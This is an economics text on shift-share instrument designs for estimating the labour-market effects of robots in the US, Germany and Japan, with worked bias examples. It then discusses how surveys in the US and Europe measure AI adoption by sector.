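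The remedy is to control for each zone's total manufacturing share, measured in the same year as the shares in the instrument. Autor and colleagues controlled for the manufacturing share at the start of each period, ten years later than the shares in their instrument. When Borusyak and colleagues measured it in the matching year and allowed for different trends in the two periods, they found smaller effects, especially on total employment. The robot study has a similar mismatch. Its instrument uses shares from 1970, while its controls for manufacturing and light manufacturing date from 1990. The published estimates don't show how much this mismatch matters.

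Acemoglu and Restrepo's robot study covers only 19 industries of different sizes, so its effective number of shifts for 1990 to 2007 must be below 19. In simulations based on the China study, Borusyak and colleagues found that with an effective number of 20, a test that should wrongly reject 5 percent of the time did so about 7 percent of the time. They considered this reasonable, but the robot study's effective number is lower than 20.

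The small number of industries also weakens the checks on premise 1. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared European robot adoption with other industry trends, the kind of test that Borusyak and colleagues recommend. Within manufacturing, adoption has a correlation of −0.41 with the share of tasks that firms could move abroad, −0.24 with the share of routine tasks and 0.22 with capital growth. With only 13 manufacturing industries, a correlation must exceed about 0.55 in either direction to be statistically significant, so these tests would miss quite large differences. Still, robots tended to go to industries with less exposure to Chinese imports and offshoring, which would make them look less harmful than they are.

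### Why ordinary standard errors are too small

Regions with similar industries also have similar errors. A furniture town in North Carolina and another in Michigan gain or lose jobs together when demand for furniture changes, whatever the technology under study. Their exposures are also similar, because the same shifts apply to similar industries. Treating the towns as two independent pieces of evidence counts almost the same event twice. Economists often allow for correlation between zones in the same state, but that doesn't account for correlation between towns in different states.

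Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018), in *Shift-Share Designs*, measured how much this matters with a placebo experiment. They took the actual employment changes of the 722 commuting zones between 2000 and 2007 and the zones' shares in 396 manufacturing industries. They then drew a random shift for each industry, 30,000 times. Random shifts have no effect on employment, so a correct test at the 5 percent level should find an effect in about 5 percent of the samples.

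| Outcome | Actual spread of the estimates | Typical standard error, clustered by state | False positives, clustered by state | False positives, robust errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment rate | 2.00 | 0.92 | 38.1% | 48.5% |
| Manufacturing employment | 1.88 | 0.76 | 44.8% | 55.7% |
| Other employment | 0.94 | 0.67 | 17.6% | 23.2% |

Clustering by state helps a little, but tests with state clusters would still have found a statistically significant effect of random numbers on the employment rate in more than a third of the samples.

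The correction groups the errors by industry instead of by location. For a simple regression of an outcome on exposure, with the shifts and exposure measured from their means and eᵣ as the error for zone r, it is

variance of β̂ ≈ Σⱼ gⱼ² (Σᵣ sᵣⱼeᵣ)² / (Σᵣ zᵣ²)²

The inner sum adds up the errors of all the zones that have industry j, so the formula no longer treats correlated errors as independent. If every zone had only one industry, this would be the same as clustering zones by industry. With the correction, the false positive rate in the placebo experiment falls to close to 5 percent. The confidence intervals in the China study widen by 23 to 66 percent, but the effects remain significant. Borusyak and colleagues get valid standard errors more simply, by running the equivalent regression across industries in standard software.

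Acemoglu and Restrepo recalculated their standard errors with the method of Borusyak and colleagues and found no systematic difference. They suggest that their controls for Chinese imports, manufacturing and routine jobs had already removed the most important shared shocks. That is plausible, but the check is only partly reassuring, because their robot study has few industries and one is much larger than the others. Adão and colleagues found that even their own corrected standard errors are too small under either condition.

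### What the estimate averages when effects differ

A robot may cost more jobs in a car town than in a city with many kinds of employer. With random shifts, the estimate is still an average of these different effects, which Borusyak and colleagues write as

β = Σᵣ Σⱼ πᵣⱼ sᵣⱼ² σⱼ² βᵣⱼ / Σᵣ Σⱼ πᵣⱼ sᵣⱼ² σⱼ²

Here βᵣⱼ is the effect of adoption in industry j on zone r, πᵣⱼ measures how strongly the shift raises adoption there, and σⱼ² is the variance of the shift. None of the weights are negative as long as a larger shift never reduces adoption. But the weights depend on the square of each industry's share of local workers, so specialised places get much more weight. Other things equal, car-making in zone A, where it employs 20 percent of workers, gets (0.20 / 0.02)² = 100 times as much weight as car-making in zone B, where it employs 2 percent. If diverse local economies absorb displaced workers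 more easily, the estimate will exaggerate the effect of robots on a typical place.

The argument from shares gives no such guarantee, because some Rotemberg weights can be negative. When shifts are measured from their mean, an industry gets a negative weight if it adopted less than average but is common in places that adopted a lot. For example, an industry that uses few robots might tend to locate near car plants. Negative weights do not distort the estimate if every industry has the same effect, since the weights still add up to one. Otherwise they can reverse its sign. If two industries have effects of −0.3 and −2.0 and weights of 1.2 and −0.2, the estimate is −0.36 + 0.40 = +0.04, even though both industries lose jobs. Borusyak and colleagues note that the weights on places can also be negative when the estimate is justified by parallel trends rather than random shifts.

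*Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2026) concludes that neither approach works well when effects differ. This seems too strong for the argument from shifts, which produces a proper average, though few people would choose that average to describe a whole economy.

### Cars in the robot study

The share of workers in car-making explains 67 percent of the variation in exposure to robots across commuting zones. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that car-making also has the largest Rotemberg weight, between 50 and 90 percent depending on the specification. They warn that their estimates may therefore be sensitive to other shocks that hit car-making areas in the same years.

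If American carmakers had lost customers after 1990 for reasons unrelated to robots, car towns would have lost jobs, and the regression would have attributed the loss to robots. With cars carrying 50 to 90 percent of the weight, each 0.1 points of such bias in the estimate for cars would move the overall estimate by 0.05 to 0.09 points.

Some evidence counts against this story. Cars dominate exposure, so the test for 1970 to 1990 mostly covers car towns, and it showed no earlier decline when zones were weighted by population. Value added in car-making, plastics and chemicals, and metal products grew by 2 to 4 percent a year between 1992 and 2007, faster than in other manufacturing industries, so a national slump in demand for American cars is an unlikely explanation. But carmakers could still have moved production from old car towns to new ones while the industry grew nationally, and shares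 from 1970 identify the old towns.

The estimate also holds without the most exposed 1 percent of zones. Seven of those ten zones are in Michigan, so the result does not depend on Detroit and its neighbours. But the standard error more than doubles without them, so much of the precision came from those ten zones.

In their main reply, Acemoglu and Restrepo split exposure into two measures, one for robots in car-making and one for robots in all other industries, and included both in the same regression. The table gives the effects on the employment rate, with standard errors in brackets.

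| Specification | Cars | Other industries | p-value for equal effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2007, controls for broad region only | −0.43 (0.08) | −0.51 (0.21) | 0.69 |
| 1990–2007, all controls | −0.46 (0.07) | −0.37 (0.12) | 0.42 |
| The same, counting every zone equally | −0.57 (0.15) | −0.45 (0.13) | 0.47 |
| 1990s and 2000s as separate periods, all controls | −0.57 (0.05) | −0.45 (0.18) | 0.54 |

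Exposure from industries other than cars has a significant negative effect on employment in every row, which is a good reply to the objection that cars alone produce the result. Wages also fell in zones exposed through these industries, by 0.72 percent (0.33) with all controls, but the estimate for two separate periods, 1.14 percent (0.74), is not statistically different from zero.

The reply is weaker as evidence that robots have the same effect everywhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo could not reject equal effects, but their estimate for other industries is imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval with all controls runs from about −0.60 to −0.14, so the true effect outside car-making could be less than a third of the estimate for cars. The standard errors allow for correlation within states but not between places with similar industries, so the correct interval may be wider.

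The split also doesn't change the basic assumptions. Outside car-making, the measure still relies on generic shares and at most 18 shifts, and a shock common to all the industries that were adopting robots would bias both estimates in the same direction. But the split is useful if a shock hit only car-making, because a reader who distrusts the evidence from cars entirely can use the estimate of −0.37 instead of −0.45, though its standard error is twice as large.

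## What using foreign adoption removes from the estimate and what it leaves in

A shock that hit the same industries in Europe and America can still bias American estimates that use European robot counts as an instrument. A small model shows how much of the bias foreign adoption does remove. The model leaves out places because a regression across industries gives the same estimate as one across places.

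### The bias in a regression across industries

Suppose three things make an industry adopt a technology: advances in what the technology can do (t), a common shock that hits the industry at home and abroad (c), and a domestic shock (d). Abroad, a foreign shock (f) takes the place of the domestic one. Then

domestic adoption: x = t + λ(c + d)

foreign adoption: z = t + λ(c + f)

change in domestic employment: y = βx + δ(c + d)

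Each industry has its own values of t, c, d and f, which are unrelated to one another. As before, β is the effect of adoption on employment. A shock raises adoption by λ and directly changes employment by δ, even if no one adopts the technology. For carmakers, t could be a better welding robot, c a wave of cheap Asian cars, d a pay rise won by American unions and f a shortage of production workers in Italy.

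Let V stand for the variance across industries. An OLS regression of y on x gives β plus a bias:

OLS bias = δλ[V(c) + V(d)] / {V(t) + λ²[V(c) + V(d)]}

Using z as an instrument for x gives β plus a different bias:

instrument bias = δλV(c) / [V(t) + λ²V(c)]

The domestic shock drops out of the estimate because foreign adoption does not contain it, but the common shock stays in. The foreign shock makes the instrument noisier but causes no bias because it does not affect domestic employment.

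As an invented example, let every variance be 1, λ = 0.5 and δ = −0.4. A one-unit shock raises adoption by 0.5 units and directly lowers employment by 0.4. The OLS bias is −0.4 / 1.5 = −0.27, and the instrument's bias is −0.2 / 1.25 = −0.16. Using foreign adoption as the instrument therefore removes 40 percent of the bias. If the technology had no effect on jobs, the instrumented estimate would still be −0.16.

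The instrument does worse when technology differs less between industries. With V(t) = 0.25, the OLS bias is −0.53 and the instrument's bias is −0.40, so the instrument removes about a quarter of the OLS bias. With no common shock, the instrument has no bias, however little technology varies.

### Why a strong first stage does not help

Economists cannot observe how many of the shocks two countries share, but they can observe the first stage, which in this model is the slope from a regression of x on z. In the table, the shared part of the shocks varies while their total variance stays at 2. "Half" is the case with one common and one domestic shock.

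| V(t) | Part of the shocks that both countries share | First stage | OLS bias | Instrument bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.67 | −0.27 | 0 |
| 1 | Half | 0.83 | −0.27 | −0.16 |
| 1 | All | 1.00 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| 0.25 | None | 0.33 | −0.53 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Half | 0.67 | −0.53 | −0.40 |
| 0.25 | All | 1.00 | −0.53 | −0.53 |

Two rows have the same first stage, 0.67, and the same correlation between domestic and foreign adoption, so an F-statistic could not distinguish them. But the instrument bias is zero in one and −0.40 in the other. The more shocks the countries share, the stronger the first stage and the more biased the estimate. If they share all of them, foreign adoption is a copy of domestic adoption and the instrument removes none of the bias.

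The American first stage, with an F-statistic of about 34, therefore shows that the same industries bought robots in the United States and Europe, but not whether they did so because robots had improved or because the same problems had hit them.

Using foreign adoption as an instrument can make an estimate worse. Suppose the domestic shock raises employment by 0.4, as when a growing firm hires staff and buys machines in the same year, while the common shock still lowers it by 0.4. With all variances at 1, the two errors cancel in OLS, so the OLS estimate is correct. The instrumented estimate keeps only the common shock and is off by −0.16. A gap between the two estimates suggests that domestic shocks or measurement errors mattered, but not that the instrumented estimate is more accurate.

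Using foreign adoption as an instrument also removes bias from errors in counting domestic adoption. The IFR, for example, reports a single stock of robots for North America, which Acemoglu and Restrepo used as the American figure because the United States accounts for more than 90 percent of that market. Random errors in the domestic count pull the OLS estimate towards zero but don't bias the instrumented estimate, provided the foreign counts don't contain the same errors.

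### Shocks that Europe and America shared

Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledged that their strategy is not "a panacea for all sources of omitted variable bias" and that it would fail if robot use in Europe were correlated with adverse shocks to American industries. For instance, import competition or another new technology could have pushed the same industries everywhere to buy robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded that neither explains their results.

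Across all 19 industries, European robot adoption has no statistically significant correlation with four other industry trends. The correlation is 0.15 with the growth of imports from China, 0.31 with the growth of imports from Mexico, 0.19 with the offshoring of intermediate goods and −0.17 with the growth of information technology capital. With 19 industries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be significant. The correlation with imports from Mexico is not negligible, but it comes from the contrast between manufacturing and the rest of the economy. Within manufacturing it is −0.03, and the regressions control for each zone's manufacturing share.

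Acemoglu and Restrepo then added controls for rival explanations to the regressions across commuting zones. Their estimate of the effect of exposure on the employment rate was −0.45 points before these additions. It was still −0.45 with a control for growth in IT capital in each zone's industries, −0.44 with one for growth in all capital, and −0.48 with one for growth in value added. Controls for Mexican imports and offshoring also left the results similar.

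A control removes only as much of a common shock as it measures. In the example with V(t) = 1, controlling for a measure of the common shock that was half signal and half noise would cut the instrument's bias from −0.16 to −0.09. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that Chinese imports, one of the measured shocks, lowered the employment rate by about 1 percentage point, 2.5 times as much as robots did. An unmeasured shock could be much smaller and still matter.

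Output data give some evidence about which other shocks could remain in the estimate. Between 1992 and 2007, each additional robot per thousand workers was associated with value added growing about 0.13 percentage points a year faster, even though employment fell. Falling demand or foreign competition would normally reduce both, so neither is likely to explain the job losses. A second labour-saving technology could explain them, because it would raise output and cut jobs, just as robots do. The obvious candidate is single-purpose automatic machinery, which the IFR does not count as robots. The control for all capital should account for some of it, but if the same plants bought both kinds of machine, the estimate partly measures automation in general.

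European robots could also have hurt American workers directly by making European goods cheaper, which would violate the exclusion restriction even without a common shock. If each unit of foreign adoption directly lowered domestic employment by 0.1 in the example with a first stage of 0.83, it would add −0.1 / 0.83 = −0.12 to the bias. Acemoglu and Restrepo thought this risk was greatest with Germany, Japan and South Korea, the leaders in robotics. They controlled for those countries' exports and again found similar effects.

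### Germany: the same design, no loss of jobs overall

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied the design to 402 German districts between 1994 and 2014. They built a separate instrument from robot adoption in each of Spain, Finland, France, Italy, Norway, Sweden and Britain. They controlled for trade with China and Eastern Europe and for investment in information and communication equipment.

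Their estimates imply that manufacturing employment grew about 1.4 percentage points less over the 20 years in a district at the 75th percentile of predicted exposure than in one at the 25th. Other employment grew about 2.2 points more, so total employment hardly differed. Each robot displaced about 1.7 manufacturing jobs. The loss fell mainly on young people, who started their careers in services instead of factories. Workers already in manufacturing became more likely to stay at their original plant, often in a different occupation.

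These two offsetting effects are less certain than their net effect of zero. Both are statistically significant with ordinary standard errors, but neither is significant at the 5 percent level with standard errors that allow for districts having similar industries.

The instruments easily passed the usual tests. The first-stage statistics were between 378 and 563. Because Dauth and colleagues had seven instruments for one variable, they could also use Hansen's J test to check whether all seven gave the same answer. The p-values ran from 0.21 to 0.43, so the test did not detect any disagreement. But if the seven countries and Germany all faced the same shock, each instrument would have the same bias, and the test would not detect it. In the first numerical example, the bias is −0.16 for every instrument.

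OLS and the instrumented regression also gave almost the same effect on total employment, 0.09 and 0.07 percent for each additional robot per thousand workers. German industries may have had few shocks that affected both robots and jobs, or most of their shocks may have been shared with the other countries, as in the rows of the table where the countries share all shocks and the two biases are equal.

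The German result is harder to interpret because manufacturing jobs were already growing faster in the districts that robots would later affect. Robots destroyed more manufacturing jobs than the estimate implies if that growth would otherwise have continued, and fewer if it was a boom that was due to end anyway.

The contrast with America could be real. Dauth and colleagues found that displacement was concentrated in districts with weaker unions, which suggests that institutions matter. But a common shock can also push the two countries' estimates in different directions. Chinese imports eliminated many American manufacturing jobs, while the average German district increased its net exports to China and Eastern Europe by almost €1,000 per worker. In the model, δ is therefore negative in America and positive in Germany, so the same design would overstate job losses in America and understate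 them in Germany. Both studies control for trade, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't eliminate it. The service jobs in Germany came mostly from exposure to robots in car-making, a big export industry. Dauth and colleagues attribute them to larger productivity gains there, but strong foreign demand for German cars could have had a similar effect.

In *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe*, Bachmann, Gonschor and colleagues (2022) followed workers in 16 European countries between 2000 and 2017, using average robot exposure in comparable countries as the instrument. They controlled for investment, trade and shifts in labour demand. They found that robots made workers less likely to lose their jobs and unemployed people slightly more likely to find one. They calculated that robots raised employment by 1 to 2 percent of the working-age population between 2004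 and 2017. Using comparable countries gives a strong first stage, but such countries also tend to have more shocks in common, and these ones probably share many because they trade so much with one another.

### Japan: from German robots to robot prices

Japanese carmakers sell much of their output abroad, so a fall in the yen can lead them to hire people and buy robots at the same time. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2019), in *Robot, Employment, and Population*, gave this example of why OLS would bias the estimated effect of robots on employment upward, especially around Toyota and Hamamatsu, where the car industry is concentrated. They therefore used German robot adoption as an instrument for Japanese adoption between 2002 and 2017. They chose Germany because it is the other leading maker of robots, so its industries should get access to new robot technology at about the same time as Japan's.

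The study covered articulated robots, which have at least three rotary joints and move somewhat like a human arm. The OLS estimate for the share of the population in work was 0.20 (standard error 0.17). With the German instrument it was −0.64 (0.26), which means that one standard deviation more exposure lowered the share by about 0.45 percentage points. One would expect the estimate to fall like this if using foreign adoption had removed the influence of favorable shocks that led Japanese carmakers to hire and automate at the same time.

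One standard deviation more exposure raised an area's employment by about 1.4 percent, although this estimate is only weakly significant. It raised population by about 2.2 percent, so the share of people in work fell. Adachi and colleagues suggest that factory jobs kept shops, schools and hospitals open, which gave people without jobs a reason to stay.

The first-stage F-statistic was 267, but it is little guide to how many industries lay behind the result. Japanese makers of transport equipment added 19 articulated robots per thousand workers. The number fell in 17 of the other 19 industries and rose by about 0.3 in the remaining two, food and chemicals. The regression therefore mostly compares car towns with other places. Anything else that helped carmakers in both Japan and Germany after 2002, such as growing demand for cars in China, would also have kept people in the cities of Toyota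 and Hamamatsu.

Ageing is another problem with pairing Germany and Japan. Acemoglu and Restrepo defended their use of European robots partly by arguing that the United States did not share Europe's shortage of middle-aged workers. Germany and Japan are both ageing fast, so the shortage is a common shock. It encourages firms to buy robots, and it may also affect who lives and works in an area.

*Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito 2022), published in the *Journal of Labor Economics* in 2024, uses robot prices instead of German adoption. It draws on Japan Robot Association records from 1978 to 2017, which list sales by industry and by application, such as welding or assembly. The paper calculates a price for each industry by weighting the price of each application by its initial share of the industry's robots. The price of welding robots fell much more than that of assembly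 robots. Carmakers mostly use welding robots and electronics firms mostly use assembly robots, so robot prices fell faster for carmakers.

They found that a 1 percent fall in robot prices raised the number of robots by 1.54 percent and employment by 0.44 percent. Using prices as the instrument across commuting zones, they estimated that one more robot per thousand workers raised employment by 2.2 percent. They put the comparable American estimate at −1.6 percent.

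Common shocks can affect prices too. If car-making booms and carmakers order more welding robots, the price may rise because suppliers are busy, or fall because suppliers can make robots in larger batches. Adachi and colleagues recalculated each industry's price without its own purchases, used export prices instead of domestic ones, and dropped the car and electrical machinery industries, which buy enough robots to influence prices. The results held up in each case, and also when they left out one application at a time. Export prices exclude Japanese demand but not a worldwide boom in car-making, so they have the same limit as foreign adoption. Dropping the big buyers is more convincing because the remaining industries are too small to move the price.

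The estimates for Japan and America may have opposite signs because the two designs measure different things, so the difference does not show that one of them failed. In the Japanese model, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's, robots displace workers only by taking on new tasks, not by doing their existing tasks more cheaply. Adachi and colleagues use price as a stand-in for both kinds of progress, arguing that advances in making robots both lower their price and widen their uses. If welding robots got cheaper without doing much more than before, the price design would find job gains even where robots' new abilities had destroyed jobs.

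### Industries that hardly use robots

Most of these studies rely on the IFR's data, in which a few industries account for nearly all robot adoption. In *Robots at Work?*, Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021) showed how this can mislead economists who compare industries. They re-examined a 2018 study by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, which found that robots raised productivity and wages across 14 industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007.

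Manufacturing industries added an average of 1.97 robots per million hours worked, and other industries, such as farming and education, added 0.08. Graetz and Michaels ranked industries in each country by how many robots they added and used the percentile as their measure. The median industry added 0.09 more robots than the industry at the 5th percentile, and the industry at the 95th percentile added 7.8 more than the median. Both gaps count as 45 percentiles, so the ranking exaggerated trivial differences between industries with almost no robots.

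Their main instrument was the share of an industry's US hours in 1980 that went to jobs robots could replace. The table gives Bekhtiar and colleagues' estimates, using that instrument, of the effect on growth of moving an industry from the bottom to the top of the ranking. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | All 14 industries | The 9 manufacturing industries |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 1.05 (0.38) | 0.21 (0.45) |
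| Labour productivity, with controls for workers' ages | 1.20 (0.31) | 0.62 (0.30) |
| Hourly wages | 0.087 (0.021) | −0.008 (0.016) |
| Hourly wages, with controls for workers' ages | 0.088 (0.036) | −0.022 (0.013) |

Most of the productivity effect and all of the wage gain came from comparing factories with farms, schools and building sites, which differ in many ways besides robots. Controlling for age restored about half of the productivity effect within manufacturing, which again suggests that ageing is related to both robot adoption and the outcomes. In the version published in 2024, Bekhtiar and colleagues still reported a halved productivity effect and a wage effect that turns from significantly positive to significantly negative.

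Graetz and Michaels's other instrument, the share of an industry's tasks that involve reaching and handling, performed worse. Robots are good at these tasks, and across all industries, those with a larger share of them adopted more robots (first-stage coefficient 2.1). Within manufacturing, however, industries with a larger share adopted fewer robots (coefficient −4.5). The positive first stage came entirely from the difference between manufacturing and other industries.

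The American robot study uses the same data, and its instrument also has one value per industry, but it does better on this test. Its first-stage coefficient is 1.19 without controls for demographics and manufacturing shares and 1.15 with them, so that estimate does not depend on comparing factory towns with the rest of the country.

With an instrument that has only one value per industry, economists also cannot control for every permanent difference between industries. Acemoglu and Restrepo addressed this by splitting the years into 1993 to 2000 and 2000 to 2007 and allowing each industry its own trend. They found that one more robot per thousand workers was associated with a 1.5 percent smaller wage bill, with a standard error of 0.5. A common shock could still explain this result if it grew stronger after 2000, but not if it pushed an industry down steadily throughout. The shock from Chinese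 imports did grow stronger, but the regression controls for it.

Bekhtiar and colleagues also repeated the industry comparison for 2008 to 2015. They found no significant effect of robots on productivity, even with all industries included, and the estimate fell from 1.05 to 0.19 (0.17). They concluded that industry averages had become too coarse for the question and that later research would need data on individual firms.

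## How AI adoption is measured by sector

Statistical offices measure AI adoption by asking a sample of firms whether they use AI, and a sector's adoption rate is the share that answer yes. They count firms because AI has no standard unit to count. One firm trains a model on its own data, another buys a chatbot subscription for each employee, and a third uses a text generator that came with its office software. The International Federation of Robotics can count industrial robots because suppliers sell them one machine at a time. In a foreign-exposure instrument for AI, the adoption rate or its growth replaces the number of robots added per thousand workers.

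### What the surveys ask

The U.S. Census Bureau asks about AI in two surveys. One is the Annual Business Survey, which covers firms with at least one paid employee. In the 2018 round, 583,000 firms answered questions on "advanced technology", a list that ran from touchscreens to machine learning (Tech Brew, 2020). The list also included autonomous vehicles, machine vision and natural language, according to ITPro Today's *Census Data Finds Low AI Adoption Rate for Enterprise*. Firms could answer that they were only testing a technology. For machine learning, 2.8 percent were using it and 0.7 percent were testing it, so counting tests as adoption would have raised the rate by a quarter. By the 2023 round, AI had become a single item beside specialized software, robotics, cloud computing and specialized equipment, and the questions covered 2020 to 2022, according to *Census Bureau's 2023 Annual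 Business Survey Provides Insight into Technology Adoption* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2025).

The other American survey, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), collects answers every two weeks. Until October 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use "in any of its business functions" (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey*, 2025). Firms can answer yes, no or do not know, so one trial within the two weeks is enough for a yes.

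Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates the European survey. The survey gives firms a list of technologies and counts a firm as an adopter if it reports using any of them for any purpose.

| | Annual Business Survey | BTOS | Eurostat's survey of ICT use in enterprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | At least 1 paid employee | Includes firms with fewer than 10 employees | At least 10 employees |
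| What counts | AI as one of five technologies (2023 round) | Systems that do tasks normally needing human intelligence, with a few examples | Any of eight listed technologies (2025) |
| Period | 2020 to 2022 (2023 round) | Last two weeks | Current use |
| Trials | Separate answer in the 2018 round | No separate answer | No separate answer |

Measured adoption depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Among EU firms that use AI, 35 percent use it for marketing and sales and only 21 percent for production, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The US Census Bureau's old question missed most of these types of use. When the bureau changed the question in November 2025, the measured adoption rate rose almost immediately from about 10 percent to 17 percent.

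Economists at the St. Louis Fed estimated that 34 percent of American firms used AI for any purpose in early 2025. They started with the 7 percent that reported using it in production and applied the relationship between production use and any use in Europe. Their estimate was twice the rate that the new question about any use found months later. Firm size explains little of the difference. The European survey's list of eight technologies may remind firms of uses that a general question does not bring to mind, and the Census Bureau did find higher rates when it added longer lists. But nobody has shown that this accounts for the whole gap.

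### Adoption rates in 2025 and 2026

Adoption in the EU rose from 7.7 percent of firms in 2021 to 20.0 percent in 2025, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, which also gives rates by sector. Some national offices have already published figures for 2026. The rate rose from 26 to 37 percent in a year in Germany (Destatis, *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026) and by 17 percentage points to 55 percent in Finland (Statistics Finland, *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026*, 2026). The Finnish sector rates in the table come from the fuller Finnish-language release, Tilastokeskus' *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026).

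For the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, covers November 2025 to January 2026. Its highest sector rates are for only very large firms, so they are not comparable with the European columns.

| Share of firms using AI | EU, 2025 | Finland, spring 2026 | US, winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | Over 60% | 96% | 50–60% (very large firms) |
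| Professional services | 40% | 79% | 50–60% (very large firms) |
| Finance | | | 50–60% (very large firms) |
| Wholesale | | 71% | |
| Electricity and utilities | 34% | | |
| Transport and storage | Generally below 12% | 36% | |
| Construction | Generally below 12% | 32% | |
| Accommodation and food | Generally below 12% | | |
| All sectors | 20% | 55% | 18% |

The overall U.S. adoption rate stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

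The same kinds of sector lead in AI adoption in Europe and the United States, as a strong first stage requires. Hotels and restaurants also had a low rate in the United States when the Census Bureau added AI to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) in 2023. Only 1.2 percent of them used AI, compared with 3.8 percent of all firms, according to the bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023).

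The European data leave out some industries that employ many Americans. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorted Eurostat's figures into 24 industries, none of which covers finance, health care or education. An economist who used the figures for those 24 industries as shifts would have no European number for American banks, which are among the heaviest users of AI.

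Another problem is that these rates are based on firms, while the shares in a shift-share measure are based on workers. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18 percent of American firms used AI, but those firms employed 32 percent of workers. In a sector with a few large adopters and many small non-adopters, the adoption rate is therefore far lower than the share of workers employed by adopters.

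### Equal adoption, unequal use

Goldschlag, of the American think tank Economic Innovation Group, compares a business whose workers need AI to make what it sells with one that has only automated its customer service. Both use AI, "but clearly not in the same way". The table shows how much two sectors with the same adoption rate can differ. It uses invented numbers and assumes that adopters and non-adopters are the same size.

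| | Sector A | Sector B |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 40% | 40% |
| Workers in those firms who use it | 50% | 20% |
| Share of those workers' hours spent using it | 20% | 5% |
| Share of all hours in the sector | 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 4% | 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.4% |

Suppose workers use AI for 4 percent of their hours in sector A and 0.4 percent in sector B, and each percentage point lowers a sector's employment by 0.5 percent. Employment then falls by 2 percent in A and 0.2 percent in B. If the adoption measure ignores intensity and gives both sectors the same value, a region with a fifth of its workers in A has the same exposure from these sectors as a region with a fifth in B. Robot counts avoid this particular mistake because they are higher for a sector with 10 robots per thousand workers than for a sector with 1.

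Many firms use AI only lightly. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues report in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* that about 70 percent of euro area firms in a late 2025 European Central Bank survey used AI to some degree, but only 7 percent used it significantly. Their shorter account, *Adopting and investing in AI* (2026), reports that 38 percent of firms made moderate or significant use of AI and 33 percent used it very infrequently or as an experiment. Significant use was most common in information technology and research and least common in construction, so a yes-or-no adoption rate probably understates how much AI use differs between the top and bottom sectors.

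Surveys of workers come closer to measuring how intensively AI is used. Among employed people in the euro area, 44 percent use AI at least weekly and about 18 percent daily, according to Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026). Another measure counts only firms that use at least three of the AI technologies Eurostat tracks. Cette and colleagues found that this share rose from around 3 percent in 2021 to about 15 percent in 2025, averaged across countries and industries. However, this measures breadth of use, so it would exclude a firm that relies on one tool all day.

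Yes-or-no adoption rates will also become less useful as they approach 100 percent. Among Finnish publishing and ICT firms, 96 percent already use AI, so their rate can rise by at most 4 points, even if their staff come to use AI for ten times as many hours. The rate in construction is 32 percent and could easily rise by 20 points. A shift defined as growth in adoption would then make construction workers look more affected by AI than programmers.

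### One label, changing technologies

Eurostat's 2021 list had seven technologies: text mining, speech recognition, natural language generation, image recognition, machine learning, process automation and autonomous robots (machines that move by themselves, such as guided vehicles in a warehouse). In 2025 Eurostat added an eighth, which Cette and colleagues call generative AI. They caution that the survey may have missed some earlier users of generative AI, in which case part of the growth up to 2025 would come from the change in the list.

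The technologies grew at very different speeds. In Cette and colleagues' averages, text mining and natural language generation each reached roughly 20 percent of firms by 2025, about four times their 2021 level. Autonomous robots remained the rarest, and firms used them mainly in vehicle making and oil refining, so a carmaker's "AI" may include some of the machines that Acemoglu and Restrepo studied as robots. Among British adopters, by contrast, 85 percent use language processing and text generation, and 7 percent use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, according to the government's *AI Adoption Research*.

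A camera that inspects welds and a chatbot that drafts emails probably don't affect employment equally. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, Colajanni (2026) found that image recognition and process automation were the types of AI most closely linked to higher labour productivity in Europe, though this is only an association.

Suppose that inspection cameras lower a firm's employment by 2 percent and chatbots lower it by 0.5 percent. If 80 percent of AI adopters have cameras and 20 percent have chatbots in 2021, adopting AI lowers employment by an average of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7 percent. If the shares are reversed in 2026, the average is 0.8 percent. The 2021 estimate would be correct for 2021, but applying it to 2026 would overstate the job losses by a factor of about two.

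Growth in adoption misses the spread of AI within firms that already use it. A factory that had AI cameras in 2021 and gave its whole office staff chatbots in 2025 counts as an adopter in both years, so its measured change is zero.

### Errors that a second survey corrects, and errors it repeats

Some mistakes in these surveys are random. The sample for a small industry happens to include too many enthusiasts, or an accountant who has never seen the software fills in the form. Let x* be a sector's true adoption, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same in two countries. Then

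domestic survey: x = x* + e

foreign survey: z = x* + v

where e and v are errors unrelated to x* and to anything else that affects employment. If the true effect on employment is β, then

OLS estimate = β × V(x*) / [V(x*) + V(e)]

instrumented estimate = β × V(x*) / [V(x*) + C(e, v)]

Here V is the variance across sectors and C(e, v) is the covariance of the two errors. With V(x*) = 1 and V(e) = V(v) = 0.5, the OLS estimate is only two-thirds of β. If the errors are independent, their covariance is zero and the instrumented estimate is exactly β. This is an advantage of using a second country, since adoption data for small industries must be quite noisy.

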